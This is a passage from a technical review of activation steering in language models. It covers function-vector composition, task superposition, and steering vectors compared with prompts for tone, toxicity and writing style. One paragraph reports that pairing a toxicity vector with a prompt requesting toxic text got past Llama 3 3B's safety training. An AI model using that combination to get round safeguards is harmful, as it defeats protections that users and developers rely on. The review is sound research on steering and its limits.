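In Llama 2 13B, the composed vector for capitals scores half as much as the extracted one, the reverse of the result in GPT-J. The composed vectors for antonyms and French also score lower than the extracted ones. Averaged over the eight operations, composed vectors score 43 per cent in GPT-J and extracted vectors score 31 per cent. In Llama 2 13B, the averages are 45 per cent for composed vectors and 49 per cent for extracted ones.

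In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two vectors' accuracies differ by at most four points on seven operations and by eight points on the first-letter operation. This is the best evidence for the parallelogram, because the two vectors perform similarly both where they succeed and where they fail. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that the vectors themselves are close.

A low score for a composed vector does not necessarily mean that addition failed. Llama 2 70B translates the last word into French correctly 84 per cent of the time after ten demonstrations, but only 17 per cent of the time with the composed vector. The vector extracted directly from the combined task does no better, at 13 per cent. The French function vector used in the sum is weak in this model even on single words.

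### Are selecting and transforming separate?

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because one mechanism selects a word from the context, another transforms it, and the vectors trigger both. The close match in Llama 2 70B fits this explanation.

The results for GPT-J are more mixed. If selecting a word and changing it were fully separate, moving from single words to the last word of a list should reduce accuracy by about the same amount for every transformation. On single words, the antonym, plural and French vectors are about equally accurate, at 48.2, 47.0 and 44.7 per cent on queries that GPT-J can answer with demonstrations. On lists, the composed vectors reach 29 per cent for plurals but only 7 for antonyms and 6 for French. The comparison is rough, because the list scores include every query and GPT-J is bad at antonyms in lists even with demonstrations. Still, the loss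 seems to depend on the transformation, which suggests that selecting a word and changing it interfere with each other for some tasks.

It is also unclear where in the model the separation would be. Every function vector sums the outputs of the same attention heads. Todd and colleagues ranked those heads on tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, which excludes copying an item from a list. Vectors built from these heads can still determine which item the model uses.

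Three of the ten heads in GPT-J also behave like induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The other seven do so less clearly or not at all. Todd and colleagues did not build the ingredient vectors from each group of heads separately, which could show whether one group carries the selection and the other the transformation.

If composition works because the two tasks use separate mechanisms, then adding vectors for two transformations, such as antonym and past tense, should work less well. The eight compound tasks cannot test this, because each one selects a word and then transforms it.

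### Chains of two transformations

The eight compounds share another property that could explain their success equally well. Selecting and transforming can be done in either order, since the capital of the last country is also the last of the capitals. Order doesn't matter in vector addition either, because $u + v = v + u$, so a sum contains no information about which task comes first.

For many chains of tasks, the order matters. Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling the result gives 1,418, but doubling 699 and then adding 10 gives 1,408. The sum of the vectors for "plus 10" and "double" is the same for both orders, so it cannot produce both answers. At best, the model always applies the tasks in the same order and gets one of the two right. Other chains work in either order, at least approximately. For example, finding the opposite of "bogus" and then translating it into Spanish gives the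 same word as translating "bogus" first and then finding the opposite.

Comparing the two kinds of chain would distinguish between the explanations. If adding vectors works for antonyms in Spanish but fails for arithmetic, the order of operations is probably the obstacle. If it fails for both, Todd and colleagues' account of selection and transformation seems more likely.

Suitable tasks for testing vector addition already exist. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) uses nine compounds of simple operations to study composition in prompts rather than by adding vectors. Several of them apply two transformations, such as opposites with past tense, or past tense with capitalisation (which would turn "pay" into "PAID").

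Todd and colleagues' vectors for the next and previous item in a sequence would allow an even simpler test of whether adding vectors chains their tasks. Adding the next-item vector at layer 9 makes GPT-J turn "Sunday" into "Monday", "z" into "a" and "21" into "22". For the same inputs, the previous-item vector gives "Saturday", "y" and "20". If the tasks chained, adding the next-item vector twice would turn "Sunday" into "Tuesday", and adding both vectors would return "Sunday". More probably, the doubled vector would only favour "Monday" more strongly. A similar effect seems to have occurred in some of Davidson and colleagues' control runs.

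#### Does the model compute the intermediate step?

Whether vectors can be chained also depends on how models handle chained tasks without intervention. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied 18 tasks of the form $g(f(x))$. In one, $f$ gives a word's antonym and $g$ translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, $f$ names a book's author and $g$ gives the author's birth year. Each prompt has ten demonstrations of the whole chain, in the question-and-answer template that Todd and colleagues used, and the intermediate answer never appears.

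Models often fail at the chain even when they can perform each step. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the examples in which a model gets both steps right separately and measured how often it gets the chain wrong. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on 20 to 100 per cent of these examples, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 per cent in Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent in the largest version, with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion.

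Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better. The failure rate was 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, and 31 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may well fail less often.

This limits what adding vectors could achieve, because even a perfect vector for a chain can only trigger a procedure the model already has, and the model has no reliable procedure for many chains. A fair test of composition would therefore use only queries the model answers correctly after seeing demonstrations of the chain, or at least report the model's score with demonstrations beside the vector's, as Todd and colleagues did.

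Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked for the intermediate answer inside the model by applying the logit lens to the residual stream at each layer and recording how highly the input, the intermediate answer and the final answer ranked. For antonyms in Spanish, the English antonym appears clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word does. For the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never becomes readable, though the model gets the year right.

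In 82 per cent of individual examples, the trace of the intermediate answer is either strong or almost absent. The trace correlates only weakly with accuracy across tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$).

The difference seems to depend on how the task relates to the model's embeddings. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples to fit a single offset from the embedding of the input to the output vector of the final answer, then tested how well it predicted the answers to the remaining examples. Where one offset works well, the intermediate answer tends to be absent ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks, and similar in the other models they tested). They conclude that models compute such tasks directly and use intermediate steps for tasks that the embeddings represent less well. It makes sense that antonyms in Spanish fall into the second group, since a fixed offset cannot produce antonyms.

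The logit lens can miss information that is present, as it did for several of Nadaf's steerable tasks, so failing to decode the director doesn't prove that the model skipped that step. Khandelwal and Pavlick obtained similar results with another decoding method and supported them by intervening on the intermediate answers. However, in an earlier study that they discuss, Yang and colleagues consistently found intermediate steps on a different set of tasks.

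Khandelwal and Pavlick did not add vectors, but their results suggest two problems with doing so. When the model goes through an intermediate step, it has to apply the antonym task in some layers and the translation task in later ones. Adding both vectors at one layer gives the model both tasks at once, and the later layers have to apply them in the right order. When the model computes the answer directly, "film to director's birth year" may be a single task, as basic to the model as "country to capital". Its vector then need not be related to the vectors for "film to director" and "person to birth year", and their sum may be a poor substitute. In that case, the $r$ terms in the formula above would be large.

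### Vision-language models

In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) added task vectors in three models that take both images and text: IDEFICS-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The compound tasks were questions about two properties of an object, such as its colour and size. They extracted one vector for each property from prompts with three demonstrations, added the two vectors and injected the sum into a prompt with an image and a query but no demonstrations.

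On ten pairs of properties in computer-generated images, IDEFICS-8B averaged 73.5 per cent with three demonstrations, 68.5 with a vector extracted from the compound task and 66.5 with the sum of the two properties' vectors. The sum of two random property vectors scored 38.6. Adding three vectors also worked for some combinations. For colour, size and material, the sum scored 96 per cent and the directly extracted vector 86, but for shape, colour and position the sum scored 52 per cent against 77. The sum was a weaker approximation in the other two models, especially LLaVA.

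These results are less impressive than they look. In the paper's examples, the answer is yes or no, so guessing would get about half right if the answers are balanced. The random sum scores below that, presumably because it often makes the model output something else or answer systematically wrongly. The results for some pairs also vary widely between the three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 34 points for the sum on shape and colour.

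Shi and colleagues add the two property vectors without the subtraction in Todd and colleagues' formula, so whatever the vectors have in common is counted twice. That seems to do little harm here. Checking for colour and checking for size are independent, and their order doesn't matter, so this is another case where addition has a good chance of working. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether addition works for chains of tasks.

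### Several tasks at once

Blending two tasks can also make a model perform either one, with some probability for each. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* calls this task superposition. If a prompt mixes examples of two tasks, the model divides its probability between the two answers, whereas composition would produce one answer that results from both tasks. For a list that starts with Italy and ends with France, a model that puts half its probability on "Rome" and half on "France" has superposed First-Capital and Last-Copy, while a model that answers "Paris" has composed them.

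In the basic experiment, which used ordinary prompting, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B prompts with 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order. In one set of tasks, the model adds two numbers and writes the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. For the query 91 + 83, one of the four correct answers had a probability of 0.52, and the others had probabilities between 0.11 and 0.22.

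In each of the four sets of tasks, every model gave at least two tasks a non-negligible median probability, but the split was often uneven. Llama 3 gave more probability to digits, and GPT-3.5 gave much more to a country's capital than to its continent or its capitalised name.

The paper describes a sum written in another language as a composition of addition and translation. But its prompts contain examples of this task, so the model doesn't have to combine addition and translation itself.

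Superposition doesn't seem to require training on mixed prompts. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with about 86 million parameters from scratch on prompts that each contained a single task, such as returning the second or the sixth character of a string. When a prompt contained equal numbers of examples of two of these tasks, the model assigned a probability of about 0.5 to each task's answer, and these probabilities changed in line with the proportions of the examples.

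#### Blending task vectors

The researchers then tried to reproduce the effect in Llama 3 8B with task vectors. The task vector from a prompt with two kinds of examples lies roughly on the line between the vectors of the two separate tasks, at a position that reflects the proportion of examples, at least in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks. They therefore blended two vectors directly,

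$$v_\lambda = \lambda\, v_1 + (1 - \lambda)\, v_2$$

and put the result into prompts without demonstrations for different values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. One pair of tasks was to copy the first or the second of two numbers, and another was to translate a number into German or Italian.

The blend made the model divide its probability between the two tasks. But it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than a mixed prompt did, especially for translation, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. In the translation test, the two correct answers were still usually the two most likely. The researchers conclude that blending vectors is enough to produce superposition but does not fully explain how mixed prompts do it.

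The weights in a blend add up to 1, and so do the weights in Todd and colleagues' formula ($1 + 1 - 1$). In both cases, whatever the vectors have in common enters the result exactly once. The parallelogram assumption also has a consequence for blends, because the diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(v_{\text{First-Capital}} + v_{\text{Last-Copy}}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v_{\text{First-Copy}} + v_{\text{Last-Capital}}\big)$$

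If the assumption held exactly, an equal blend of the tasks that lead to "Rome" and "France" would be the same vector as an equal blend of the tasks that lead to "Italy" and "Paris". The vector would not distinguish the two pairs, so the model might give some probability to all four answers. If it gave probability only to "Rome" and "France", it would be treating each combination as a separate task.

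One set of tasks in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* has the right structure for this test, since it asks for the first or last letter of a word in lower or upper case. However, the prompts contained examples of all four tasks, and all three models gave almost no probability to the last-letter answers. Prompts with examples of only two tasks, differing in both letter position and case, would be more informative.

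Superposition has little practical use so far. After the model writes the first token of an answer, it usually continues with a single task, because that token is now evidence for the task. The researchers call this "generation collapse" and suggest that new methods of choosing tokens might avoid it. However, in the Qwen 1.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally ranked more of the correct answers to six numerical tasks among their top outputs, and their probabilities more closely matched the mix of task examples in the prompt.

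Adding vectors for style traits, such as formality and brevity, is a looser kind of combination than either of these, because a text can be somewhat formal and somewhat brief, while an answer like "Paris" is either right or wrong.

### One task as a sum over its demonstrations

Function vectors are also approximately additive within a single task. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how each demonstration in a prompt contributes to the function vector, so they computed a separate vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many. They tested five ordinary tasks, such as country to capital, and five ambiguous ones, in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

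To isolate one demonstration, they blocked the attention of the last token so that it could reach only that demonstration and the query. The heads' outputs then give a partial vector $v_i$ for demonstration $i$. They did this for all $n$ demonstrations in a prompt and fitted the weights in

$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

The same weights apply to a whole batch of prompts, so $w_2$, for example, is the weight of whichever demonstration comes second. This makes the test harder to pass than fitting new weights to every prompt.

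In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum was close to the actual vector. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925 on every task, and the sum explained at least 87.5 per cent of the variance on average. When Wang and colleagues injected the weighted sum into zero-shot prompts, it recovered most of the actual vector's accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks in two Gemma models, the sum reached between 82 and 112 per cent of the actual vector's accuracy.

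A head's output is by definition a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, but Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a good fit, because the weights depend non-linearly on the prompt and blocking some demonstrations could change how the heads attend to the others. In one of their two controls, randomly rearranging the components of the partial vectors destroyed the fit almost entirely.

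Partial vectors from the wrong prompt still gave a cosine similarity of about 0.80 to 0.85 in many cases. Much of each partial vector is therefore common to all prompts for the same task, and only the remaining improvement depends on the particular demonstrations. This is desirable in a task representation, but it makes the 0.925 less striking.

The weights are more informative when some demonstrations are ambiguous. In a task that puts verbs into the past tense, examples such as "let → let" fit copying equally well, while examples such as "make → made" fit only the past tense. Wang and colleagues used prompts with five demonstrations, of which only the second and fourth were unambiguous. In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01, so the two unambiguous examples account for most of the vector.

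When the researchers prevented demonstrations from attending to one another, the weights were much more even and tended to increase towards the end of the prompt. The model evidently compares the demonstrations before combining them. With ten demonstrations, this comparison raised the share of the heads' attention on the unambiguous examples from 32 to 61 per cent.

Every partial vector in the sum represents the same task, so this is not composition in Todd and colleagues' sense, which combines two tasks. The sum is closer to a weighted average of the evidence for one task. A good fit here does not imply that adding the antonym vector to the Spanish vector gives the vector for Spanish antonyms.

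If each demonstration contributes its own partial vector, then a prompt with examples of two tasks should produce a weighted sum of the vectors for both. That sum would lie between the two tasks' vectors, as the mixed task vectors in Llama 3 do. Wang and colleagues point out that this may explain superposition, but they call the connection only suggestive and did not test mixed prompts. They also used only one-step mappings, so it is not known whether a demonstration of a compound task, such as giving the capital of the last country in a list, contributes one partial vector for the whole task or separate ones for selecting the country and naming its capital.

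## Steering style and toxicity with vectors, compared with prompting

A word-level task usually has one right answer, such as "Paris" or "cold", but tone depends on words throughout a text. Making a rude email polite may mean changing its greeting, its verbs and its last line. Researchers who want to control tone, toxicity or sentiment therefore mostly compute a vector from pairs of texts, not from prompts that demonstrate a task. The obvious alternative is prompting, where the user asks the model for a politer email.

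### How to build and apply an in-context vector

Brumley and colleagues build in-context vectors by closely following Liu and colleagues' recipe. Each pair of texts $(x_i, y_i)$, in which $y_i$ has the wanted property and $x_i$ lacks it, yields one difference between activations:

$$d_i = h(y_i) - h(x_i)$$

The vector is the principal direction of these differences, the single direction along which they are largest overall:

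$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_{i} (u \cdot d_i)^2$$

Its sign is chosen to point from $x$ towards $y$. Closely related methods take the plain average of the differences.

Suppose the activations have only three numbers, where the first tracks politeness and the other two track the subject of the sentence. Three pairs might give the differences $(3, 1, 0)$, $(3, -1, 1)$ and $(3, 0, -1)$. The changes in subject cancel, so the average is $(3, 0, 0)$ and the principal direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, both of which point only towards politeness. The two methods give different directions when the shared part is weak. With the differences $(1, 3, 0)$, $(1, -3, 3)$ and $(1, 0, -3)$, the average still points towards politeness, but the principal direction points entirely towards the subject.

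To steer, the researchers add the vector to the state at every layer and every token position, with a strength $\lambda$ that they choose:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Adding the vector at every token suits tone, because a polite text should be polite throughout. It would be much less useful for the task of giving a word's opposite, since only one word in the answer should be an opposite.

The extraction also suits tone. Toxic sentences and their polite rewrites all differ in roughly the same way, whereas "hot → cold" and "up → down" share very little once the words themselves are subtracted. To get a usable vector for word-level tasks, Brumley and colleagues had to write both texts of a pair as the same question, with the correct answer in one and a few random words in the other. These pairs all differ in whether the answer fits the task. On capitalising words, the chat version of Llama 2 7B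 reached 28.8 per cent accuracy with no vector, 25.9 per cent with a vector from plain pairs, 66.5 per cent with one from the question-and-answer pairs, and 97.1 per cent with a function vector.

### Function vectors and in-context vectors on the same tasks

Brumley and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on four word-level tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitalising words and naming capital cities) and two tasks on whole texts. In the detoxification task, the model should respond to a toxic sentence with a clean one. In the sentiment task, it should turn a negative review into a positive one. To make the pairs for these two tasks, they had GPT-4 rewrite toxic sentences and one-star Yelp reviews from existing data sets. The function vectors follow Todd and colleagues' settings for Llama 2 7B.

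The toxicity score is the share of outputs that a safety classifier did not mark as unsafe with a probability above 0.9. A second classifier judged sentiment. To measure fluency, the researchers counted how many of each output's words were distinct and computed its entropy, which falls when the text is repetitive.

Function vectors won on all four word-level tasks, whether the prompts had no demonstrations, shuffled ones or ordinary sentences. In-context vectors won on both detoxification and sentiment. Brumley and colleagues give exact figures for the two whole-text tasks only for vectors from question-and-answer pairs:

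| Measure | Toxicity: no vector | Toxicity: function vector | Toxicity: in-context vector | Sentiment: no vector | Sentiment: function vector | Sentiment: in-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the wanted property (%) | 67.2 | 40.5 | 96.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 86.5 |
| Distinct words (%) | 83.2 | 82.1 | 47.4 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 75.8 |
| Entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

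The in-context vectors score highly but also produce badly damaged text. One toxic sentence got a reply that repeated "A:" on line after line, which is non-toxic but meaningless. Before scoring, the researchers discarded outputs with an entropy below 2.0, and they counted a vector only if at least 60 per cent of its outputs remained. The 96.2 per cent therefore covers only the remaining outputs, and the vector may have ruined many others.

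When Brumley and colleagues went back to plain pairs for these two tasks, fluency improved considerably and the steering became somewhat weaker. Their main results use these pairs, and the in-context vectors still beat the function vectors. On sentiment, however, two vectors built from the same number of pairs and added at the same strength could have very different effects, depending on which pairs the researchers had drawn.

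The function vectors made performance on both tasks worse than using no vector, although the toxicity figure has a standard deviation of 33 points. Brumley and colleagues attribute this to the attention heads. The top 20 heads had a large causal effect on naming capitals and little on detoxification, and across tasks this effect predicted how well the function vector worked. They suggest that no small set of heads controls behaviour such as politeness. The way causal effect is measured may also be part of the reason. The measure tracks the probability of the correct answer, but a polite rewrite can begin with the same words as the original, so the first token would indicate little about its tone.

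The comparison also gives the in-context vectors an advantage, because Brumley and colleagues searched for the best strength and number of pairs for each task but left the function vectors at their standard settings. Moving the function vector from a third of the way up the model to the middle layer raised the average score on the two whole-text tasks by 10 per cent, and adding it at two middle layers raised it by up to 21 per cent. Fluency began to collapse when they used more than two layers. Function vectors evidently contain some information about tone, but the usual injection depth, which Todd and colleagues chose for word-level tasks, does not use it fully.

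### What a fair test against a prompt needs

Brumley and colleagues did not test an instruction such as "rewrite this politely". They also dropped the word "Paraphrase:", which Liu and colleagues had added to their prompts, to see what the vector does alone. That is a sensible way to study a vector, but it can't show whether a vector is worth using instead of an instruction.

A fair test gives the prompt and the vector the same information. If the vector comes from a hundred pairs of toxic and polite sentences, the prompt should contain as many of those pairs as will fit. Researchers should tune the prompt's wording as carefully as the vector's strength, using examples outside the test set. Tuning the strength is essential because the vector has no effect if it is too weak and garbles the text if it is too strong.

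The test also needs separate scores for toxicity, fluency and whether the meaning survives. If the input is "The idiots at the desk lost my bag", the reply "Thank you for your message" drops the complaint, while "The staff at the desk lost my bag" keeps it. Both replies would pass a toxicity classifier and a fluency measure. Brumley and colleagues measured only the target property and fluency.

The three comparisons with prompting below, from 2025 and 2026, meet some of these conditions. None of them includes the vector's training examples in the prompt, so they show how vectors compare with instructions but not with in-context learning.

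### Adding a concept to a response

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several steering methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In each test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For the steering methods, they had a language model write 72 responses that express the concept and paired these with 72 ordinary responses from the model under test.

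A second language model gave every output a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The combined score is at most 2, and it is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. For example, a response that mentions bridges throughout but ignores the question scores 0.

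| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
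| Principal component of differences | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |

Prompting beat the vectors by a wide margin, even though the vectors were tuned more. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and used the best one on the other half. For prompting, a language model wrote one prompt from a description of the concept, and they scored one output from it. Prompting also improved much more with the larger model than any of the vectors did, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence of a trend.

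The method in the last row resembles the in-context vector because both are principal directions of activation differences, but Wu and colleagues paired the activations at random. Roughly half of their pairs therefore contain two examples of the concept or two without it, and the difference within such a pair doesn't help identify the concept. In-context vectors use matched pairs about the same content and are added at every layer, whereas AxBench adds its vectors at one. The score of 0.127 probably underestimates in-context vectors, and the difference of means may be a better guide.

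Many of the concepts are also closer to topics or single words than to tone. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They note that these labels tend to miss abstract concepts. A vector might do better on a property like politeness, which affects a whole text.

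Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the poor result for sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They used supervised data to help select and label the features, and came close to the fine-tuning baseline on the same benchmark. In Wu and colleagues' figures, that baseline is well behind prompting (0.615 against 0.894), so sparse autoencoders do better than first reported but still trail prompting.

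### Changing the tone of a summary

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared steering vectors with prompts for controlling four properties of summaries: sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. Each vector is the difference in activations between the two texts in a pair, averaged over 100 pairs. It is closely related to the in-context vector, though they add it at fewer layers. The prompts ask for a summary and add an instruction, such as to emphasise optimistic viewpoints or use simple language.

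The table shows their results for the smallest Llama model on news articles. Higher readability scores mean more complex language, and a positive vector strength steers the model towards simpler language.

| Property | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
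| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a strength of 1, the vector has about the same effect as the prompt. At 2, it changes sentiment and topic far more than the prompt can, but it simplifies the language less than it did at 1. The prompt is better at making the language more complex. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better than prompting in small models, but prompting improves more with model size, and the two are about equal in larger models.

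The prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, but strong vectors damaged it. The model first invented facts that matched the steering, such as pleasant events when the vector favoured positive sentiment. At higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the steered property. Braun and colleagues measured quality partly by comparing each summary with a reference summary, so of the three tests, only theirs comes close to measuring whether meaning was preserved. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones.

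Toxicity was the hardest property to control. The articles and chats contain almost no toxic text, so the researchers could not test whether a vector reduces it. Llama 3 8B was hard to make more toxic until the strength reached about 2, and by then the quality of the text had collapsed, often into loops of toxic words. They attribute this difficulty to the model's safety training. Adding the toxicity vector also made the sentiment of Qwen 3 32B's summaries more negative, but the sentiment vector did not make them more toxic.

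Using a prompt and a vector together gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar change. The combination also did more damage to text quality, but Braun and colleagues judge it the best compromise between control and quality at moderate strengths. It also bypassed the safety training of Llama 3 3B, which wrote coherent toxic summaries when a prompt asking for toxic text was combined with a vector at moderate strength, but not with either alone.

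These prompts were fixed, untuned instructions, and the researchers chose the layers for the vectors by rule of thumb, so either method might do better with more careful tuning.

### Reducing toxicity at selected tokens

If a vector damages text because it pushes tokens that need no pushing, a researcher could add it only where the text is going wrong. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, tried this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a data set of prompts that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Their steering direction $v$ combines the ten sparse autoencoder features that most distinguish toxic from neutral text, and a switch $m_t$ turns the vector on or off at each token $t$:

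$$h'_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v, \qquad m_t = 1 \text{ if } h_t \cdot u \le \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

For detoxification, $\alpha$ is negative and $u$ points away from toxicity. The switch is therefore on when the state at a token is too toxic, and the threshold $\tau$ determines what share of tokens the method steers. A second version turns the switch on at random, with a higher probability when recent tokens were also too toxic, so a sustained drift towards toxicity gets more steering than a single toxic word.

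Eshraghi and colleagues also gave the model a safety instruction that they had refined over several rounds, so theirs is the only one of the three comparisons with a tuned prompt. They set the vector's strength to the highest value that preserved fluency on separate data. Both selective methods reduced toxicity more than the instruction did, except when they could steer only a very small share of the tokens.

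To measure how much steering degrades ordinary answers, they steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered 200 ordinary instructions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values mean more fluent text. The last two columns show how often each of two judge models preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

| Method | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | GPT-5 mini's preference (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference (%) |
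|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Safety instruction | 23.5 | 0.90 | 42.4 | 46.3 |
| Vector at every token | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Vector at a random half of tokens | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| Vector at the least clean half | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| Vector at half, weighted by recent drift | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2 | 55.6 |

Adding the vector at every token, as in-context vectors do, nearly doubled the perplexity. Adding it only to the half of the tokens that needed it most left the text almost as fluent as before, and both judges preferred those answers to the unsteered ones. When the researchers steered the model towards fear or sadness instead, adding the vector to about half the tokens achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the full effect.

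Braun and colleagues tried a similar switch in their summaries, skipping any token whose state was already beyond the average positive example. This also reduced the damage but weakened the control.

Eshraghi and colleagues' result appears to contradict AxBench, where prompting won easily. One likely reason is that they used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so a safety instruction is a weak baseline. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues used instruction-tuned models. The judges rated the prompted answers poorly, which fits this explanation, since even a well-written instruction seems to have distracted the model more than it helped.

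Steering methods for toxicity are also still improving. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes one that reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 8.2 in Gemma 2 2B and 8.1 in Llama 3 8B, with little loss of ability. The toxicity test compares it with other steering methods but not with prompting, so it doesn't show how much an instruction would have reduced toxicity.

### Writing preferences and several traits at once

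Users often want a particular style, such as bullet points, short sentences or a sarcastic tone, and usually want several of these together. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for 36 such preferences by having Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer simple questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with and without the wanted style. Each vector is the difference between the average activation over all answer tokens with the style and the average without it. They chose the layer and strength that most increased the trait while a judge model still rated the text's coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

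Even in this favourable setting, some traits barely appeared or made the output incoherent. The ten most steerable traits in both models included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. The ten least steerable included rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and third-person narration. Emoji worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

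Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the vectors work best for habits the models already have and for traits that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, so adding the same vector at every token is a poor way to control it. This fits the division between function vectors and in-context vectors, since rhyme, like a word-level function, requires particular words at particular places.

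When the researchers moved the vectors from the simple questions to the summaries and emails of a writing benchmark, traits weakened more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and sections with headings weakened a lot in both models, but tweet style became much stronger. The researchers attribute these changes to both the task and the judge, so some of the apparent loss may come from the scoring.

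Combining traits was harder still. In the simplest method, each vector enters at its own layer with its own strength. Another method first removes from the second vector whatever it shares with the first. A third scales all $n$ vectors to length 1, averages them and adds the result at a single layer with one strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

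The next table gives the results for two traits at a time. The trait score runs from 0 to 100 and is averaged over the two traits. The loss is relative to steering for each trait alone.

| Model | Method | Trait score | Loss | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Separate layers | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Shared part removed | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Equal lengths, layer 20 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 |
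| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate layers | 53.0 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shared part removed | 56.5 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Equal lengths, layer 20 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and only the equal-length method kept the text coherent in both models. One trait often dominated the other. With four traits on the writing tasks, most methods produced text that no longer showed any of them.

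Coherence improved as the researchers added more vectors by the equal-length method, because averaging the vectors weakens the push on the model. If $n$ vectors of length 1 are at right angles to one another, their average has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two vectors and 0.5 for four. Each trait then gets only $1/n$ of the strength, or a quarter when there are four, so the traits fade too. Raising $\alpha$ would restore them but reduce coherence somewhat, and Subbiah and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ would need tuning again whenever the number of traits changes.

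They did not test a prompt that lists the four preferences. Prompts did well on single concepts, so an instruction-tuned model given such a prompt would probably satisfy more of the preferences than four vectors do, but nobody seems to have compared the two on this benchmark.

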